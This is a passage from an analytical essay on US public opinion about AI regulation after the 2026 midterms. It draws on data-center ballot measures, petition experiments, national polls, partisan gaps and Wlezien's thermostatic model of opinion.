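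Most of these questions were about data centers, and people can oppose them without supporting AI safety rules. When TrueDot asked what worried people most about data centers, 23 percent chose higher electricity bills and 15 percent chose harm from AI.

Lundry counted 47 local ballot measures on data centers, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them with 73 percent of about 260,000 votes. (Mills gives 40 of 41, probably because the two counts define a data center measure differently.) Restriction won an average of 76 percent where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64 percent where it didn't. It averaged only 51 percent on five measures that would have set up a procedure, such as a citywide vote on large developments. AI safety rules such as mandatory testing and independent review are also procedures, so they may do worse at the ballot box than in polls, although five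 local votes, some of them about zoning in small townships, aren't reliable evidence of this.

In Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), Christian Britschgi argues that pundits underrated data centers as an election issue. He points out that three percent named it as their top concern, when practically nobody would have in 2024, and that anger about data centers adds to anger about prices. He concedes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, but thinks this happened because Republican candidates had also turned against data centers. If so, voters could feel strongly about the issue without it affecting their votes much, because the candidates agreed on it.

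CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most self-identified Republicans opposed having a data center in their area, but they predominantly voted for Republican candidates, whose president was the technology's most prominent supporter. Their opposition showed up in an exit poll and a local referendum, but it didn't outweigh party loyalty in their choice of candidates.

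### Restraining AI or helping the people it displaces

Signing a petition takes more effort than answering a poll but less than changing a vote. In a three-country experiment by Battiston and colleagues, conducted in October and November 2024, almost 43 percent of participants said they would sign a Change.org petition about AI and automation. They got a link to it at the end of the survey, and about 3 percent of the whole sample signed.

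Roughly one person signed for every 14 who promised to. That rate probably understates how many people cared, since signing meant leaving a paid survey for another website and giving a name. But the gap between promising and signing is worth remembering when 86 percent of a sample supports something.

The petitions also offer some evidence on what people want from politicians. The first called for policies to promote AI, the second for policies to protect workers from it, and the third for both. Among participants who had read no political statement beforehand, 17 percent intended to sign the protective petition, 16 percent the combined one and 12 percent the promotional one. Among those who actually signed, 52 percent chose the combined petition, 36 percent the protective one and 12 percent the promotional one. Those who signed were therefore more moderate than those who said they would,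 though only about 340 people signed.

Participants could also choose any number of nine policies. Some would restrain the technology or the companies behind it, such as stronger regulation, a tax on robots or breaking up large technology firms. Others would compensate people who lose out, such as higher unemployment benefits, a universal income or training. The political statements slightly raised support for regulating technology companies, and raised support for redistribution and education by similar amounts. The experiment gives little sign that voters see restraint and compensation as alternatives, though politicians, with limited money and time, may have to choose between them.

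A survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians suggests that people's preferred AI policies depend on what they expect AI to do. Sophie Borwein and colleagues sorted respondents into four groups by their beliefs about AI's effects on jobs, prices and products (Dolan 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that would delay or prevent job losses, including heavy regulation or bans. Optimists preferred education, retraining and financial help for workers who have to change industries. Bad news that turns optimists into pessimists could therefore shift support from helping displaced workers toward restricting AI without changing the share who want the government to act.

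Both studies are about work. Compensation can't address catastrophic risk, so people who fear losing control of AI can only ask for restraint.

### Whether support survives a cost

Support for a policy often shrinks when a poll question mentions a drawback. Yet in Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. In the Fox News poll, 80 percent of voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

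These results are weaker evidence of firm support than they appear, because the drawback in Quinnipiac's question was slower AI development, which for most Americans is closer to a benefit. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8 percent thought it was too slow.

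The people who did not think AI was moving too fast are a better test. They made up 36 percent of AP-NORC's sample, and 14 percent of Quinnipiac's sample did not support the standards. Even if all of that 14 percent came from people who were content with the pace or wanted it faster, the share who accepted a slowdown they had not asked for would be at least

36 − 14 = 22 percent of the public

or about three in five of those who did not think AI was moving too fast. This assumes that both polls, which took place at about the same time, describe the same public. Support for safety standards therefore does extend beyond the people who would welcome a slowdown for its own sake.

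Stricter measures lose more support. When Quinnipiac University offered four options for the pace of AI development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. A year earlier, a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which itself calls for a pause, found that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Opinion may have changed, but more likely, many people who agree to a pause when it is the only proposal would prefer something milder. *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that CNBC found a similar preference among Trump's core supporters. Nearly 55 percent of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27 percent favored a pause.

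None of these questions mentions a downside of regulation that respondents would experience themselves, such as a more expensive chatbot, a medical tool that arrives two years late or a lost job at an AI firm. Some people already associate AI itself with higher bills. According to Lundry, 76 percent of Texas voters in a University of Houston poll expected a new local data center to raise their electricity bill. Companies that warn about the cost of regulation would have to persuade people who hold this view.

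### Arguments against regulation

President Trump's main argument against slowing AI development is that China would gain an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The preference was even clearer in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), which reports that eight in ten voters wanted careful development to manage the risks and two in ten wanted rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cites a poll in which 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred a careful approach over being first to get extremely powerful AI.

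Poll questions that offer a choice between "careful" AI development and development "as fast as possible" probably understate the force of the argument that a country must keep up with its rivals, because "careful" sounds better whatever the subject. In Gallup's 2025 poll on military AI, support for AI-enabled weapons was 14 points higher when respondents were asked to suppose that other countries already had them. The argument may have little effect while the rival is behind or level, and much more once people believe it has something dangerous that their own country lacks.

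Foreign policy may also divide people who agree about rules at home. In the Fox News poll in May, 51 percent of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans favored acting independently. This division matters because an agreement with China is the most obvious reply to the argument that China would not slow down. But the parties don't always divide over international agreements. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* found that 75 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats favored an international treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets without human control.

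That program, part of the University of Maryland, runs the most demanding test of counter-arguments. It briefs respondents on each proposal, then presents arguments on both sides before asking their opinion. Its summer 2025 survey of 1,202 adults included a proposal to require AI that makes important decisions, such as those on hiring or health care, to pass a government test. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against such rules convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. Even so, the researchers concluded that the public is "more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI" than of regulation.

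The program repeated the exercise in competitive states and districts in 2026. In nearly all of them, every proposal won two-thirds of both Democrats and Republicans, according to Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026*. If opponents' arguments convinced about as many people there as in the national survey, at least a quarter of respondents (59 + 67 − 100 = 26 percent) found an argument against the rule convincing and supported it anyway, which is stronger evidence of firm support than a quick yes to a pollster.

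The briefings may have raised support for the proposals. Before it introduces the first rules, the questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation (2025) lists problems that AI programs have already caused, such as false information, flawed decisions and unintended bias. In a real campaign, people would hear one side raise these problems and the other dispute them. Campaigns also repeat their arguments for months, while respondents in a consultation read each argument once.

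A single message seems to do little. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups. But with about 750 people per group, the margin of error for a difference is nearly five points, so they could not have detected the optimistic statement's original 2.6-point effect even if all of it had lasted.

Companies and the White House also object to the growing number of state laws. According to the National Law Review, a White House draft framework asks Congress to override state laws that impose undue burdens and to set one "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of what it calls fifty discordant ones. Voters appear to dislike the override. When Congress considered a ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, Common Sense Media's *Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI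 Laws* reported a poll in which voters in both parties opposed it. But the group campaigns for child safety, and its poll focused on harm to children, an area where the White House framework would let states keep some of their laws. The ban also included no federal rules to replace the state ones. Someone could oppose it and still prefer a single strict national law, so the poll largely doesn't test whether voters would prefer one national standard to a patchwork of state laws.

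The most damaging argument against regulation may be that it would serve AI companies. AI's critics also make this argument, and an opponent of regulation could use it without defending AI. In Verasight's June poll, 43 percent thought the rules that AI companies propose for their own industry are mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9 percent thought they are mainly designed to protect the public, and 15 percent thought both motives count equally. The other 33 percent didn't know enough to judge. Distrust of the industry is a large part of why people want rules, so they may turn against a bill once they learn that AI companies support it.

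### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

Majorities of both parties favor regulation, but the gap between them varies. In July, YouGov asked about the pace of AI development, and AP-NORC did so in September. The table also includes polls by Fox News, Verasight and the University of Southern California.

| Source | Answer | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, April | AI needs significant regulation | 65 | 54 | 11 |
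| Balara, May | Protecting the public comes before innovation | 83 | 77 | 6 |
| YouGov, July | AI is advancing too quickly | 68 | 56 | 12 |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| Millman, October | Government does too little to regulate AI | 86 | 68 | 18 |

The two questions about pace are nearly alike. From one to the other, the Democratic share rose from 68 to 76 percent, while the Republican share stayed about the same. The pollsters use different samples and methods, so this is weak evidence of a trend, but it agrees with Navigator's finding that Democrats accounted for most of the rise in support for regulation over the year to October. In both cases the parties moved apart because Democrats became more worried, not because Republicans became less so.

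Zaller's account would predict a worse outcome for regulation, in which Republicans follow Trump, who has dismissed the warnings. So far they mostly haven't. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports a May poll in which only 13 percent of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, and about three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies to work out themselves. Broad principles are weak enough for most AI companies to accept, so this majority would probably split over an actual bill. Trump voters were also evenly divided on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, at 42 percent each.

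One reason for the slow response may be that voters don't associate AI with either party. When AP-NORC asked which party would do a better job on AI, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent chose the Republicans and 39 percent said they trusted neither. An earlier Fox News poll, in April, was also close, with 51 percent for the Democrats and 46 percent for the Republicans. But Borwein and colleagues found that beliefs about AI's economic effects already line up with party preferences, and they warn that politicians could easily exploit the difference. If politicians do, the parties may argue over whether to restrain AI or compensate people for its economic effects, and voters on both sides could still tell pollsters that they want more regulation.

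Support for AI regulation may also divide along lines of trust in institutions. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analyzed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 that covered both milder measures, such as slowing AI development, and outright bans. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support both kinds of measure, while those who trusted AI companies or the technology itself more were less likely to. These correlations from one survey don't show that a change in trust would change anyone's view of regulation.

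If trust does affect support for regulation, distrust of technology companies would now raise it while distrust of government would lower it. In the University of Southern California survey, 71 percent of Americans did not trust large technology companies at all to do what is best for society in developing data centers, and 59 percent said this of the national government. Fox News reported in early 2026 that 63 percent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same as in 2023. Demand for regulation grew over those years despite this low trust.

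But "the government" in these questions means whoever holds office. Democrats who want more regulation in 2026 are asking for it from an administration they distrust, and Republicans might want less of it if a Democratic president appointed the regulators. The 74 percent who support a bipartisan agency may do so partly to avoid that problem.

### What happens to demand when laws pass

Even if nobody changes their mind about AI, poll answers will probably change once Congress acts. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien described the reason in the 1990s in his thermostatic model of public opinion. A thermostat switches the heating on when a room is colder than its setting and off when the room is warm enough. In the same way, people call for more of a policy when the government does less than they want and stop calling when it catches up. Wlezien studied opinion on federal spending and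 found, for example, that Americans' demand for more defense spending fell after spending rose. In symbols,

*R* = *P*\* − *P*

where *P*\* is the amount of policy that people want, *P* is the amount that exists, and *R* is their demand for more.

Suppose a woman wants AI regulation at level 7 on a ten-point scale and the current level is 2. Her *R*, the gap between the two, is 5, and she tells pollsters that the government should regulate AI much more. Congress then passes a testing law that raises the level to 5. Her *R* falls to 2, and she now says "somewhat more". If a second law raises the level to 7, she says that regulation is about right. A newspaper could report that support for AI regulation had collapsed, although her preferred level is still 7.

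The model implies that strong answers should weaken before the overall majority shrinks. If a federal law passes, the share of Americans who want "much more" regulation of the AI industry, 59 percent in YouGov's March poll, should therefore fall first. The model also distinguishes two kinds of question that news reports often treat as one. Questions about whether the government does too little measure *R*, which a law should lower. Support for making companies publish safety tests is closer to *P*\*, and a law that requires publication needn't change it. Pollsters who ask both kinds of question will be able to tell whether people are satisfied or have lost interest. Gallup's question on gun laws could not distinguish the two after Congress passed a gun law in 2022.

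Vivid incidents and institutional endorsement affect how strict people want the rules to be (*P*\*), while laws and deregulation affect how strict the rules are (*P*). An increase in the share who say the government does too little could come from growing fear, or from people noticing that Washington is trying to override state laws. The second explanation would fit Democrats especially well, since they are more inclined to see the Trump administration as removing protections. Polls that ask only whether people want "more" or "less" regulation can't distinguish the two explanations.

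The model works only if people notice what the government does. States passed chatbot laws throughout the first half of 2026, but the share of Americans who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government does too little on AI did not fall. The laws may have been too narrow to satisfy people, or few people may have heard of them. In Verasight's June poll, 56 percent of adults said they weren't familiar enough with a dispute between the government and Anthropic over an AI model's safety to say whom they trusted more, which suggests that many people don't follow such matters.

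### Consensus or easy agreement

People who think the consensus is broad and durable can point out that Fox News, Quinnipiac, AP-NORC and university researchers all find majority support for regulation, despite using different methods. Heavy users of AI agree with non-users, and Republicans agree with Democrats even though their own president argues the opposite, which is unusual in American politics. Many people keep supporting rules after reading good arguments against them. On this view, the midterms show little about how firm the support is, because an issue rarely decides elections when few candidates take the unpopular side. Where data centers, the most visible part of the industry, were on the ballot, voters of both parties turned out and restricted them by three to one.

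Public support may instead be weak, because agreeing takes respondents little effort and nobody has yet tried seriously to change their minds. "Safety standards" and "guardrails" are hard to oppose, and people can support them without knowing what they would involve. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, only 24 percent knew that chatbots like ChatGPT work by prediction. Most people would not say that the government should have the final word on safety, and about one in 14 of those who promised to sign a petition did so. Opponents of regulation also have money that they have barely used to change public opinion. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million when it launched in August 2025, and it has focused on supporting friendly candidates in both parties. Pollsters have not tested how support would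 hold up against a campaign opposing a particular bill, with advertisements about lost jobs and Chinese missiles.

The evidence suggests that public support for regulating AI is firm but that people are less settled on which rules they want. Only 9 percent of Verasight's respondents preferred minimal regulation, so opinion would have to shift a great deal for that to become the majority view. But support for a particular bill could fall well below support for regulation in general, because the bill would have to name an enforcer, set a penalty and decide whether to override state laws, and the public is divided or has hardly formed an opinion on those points. That leaves legislators with a good deal of freedom. A member of Congress who votes against a safety bill would disappoint a large majority of constituents, but very few of them said in November that AI decided their vote.
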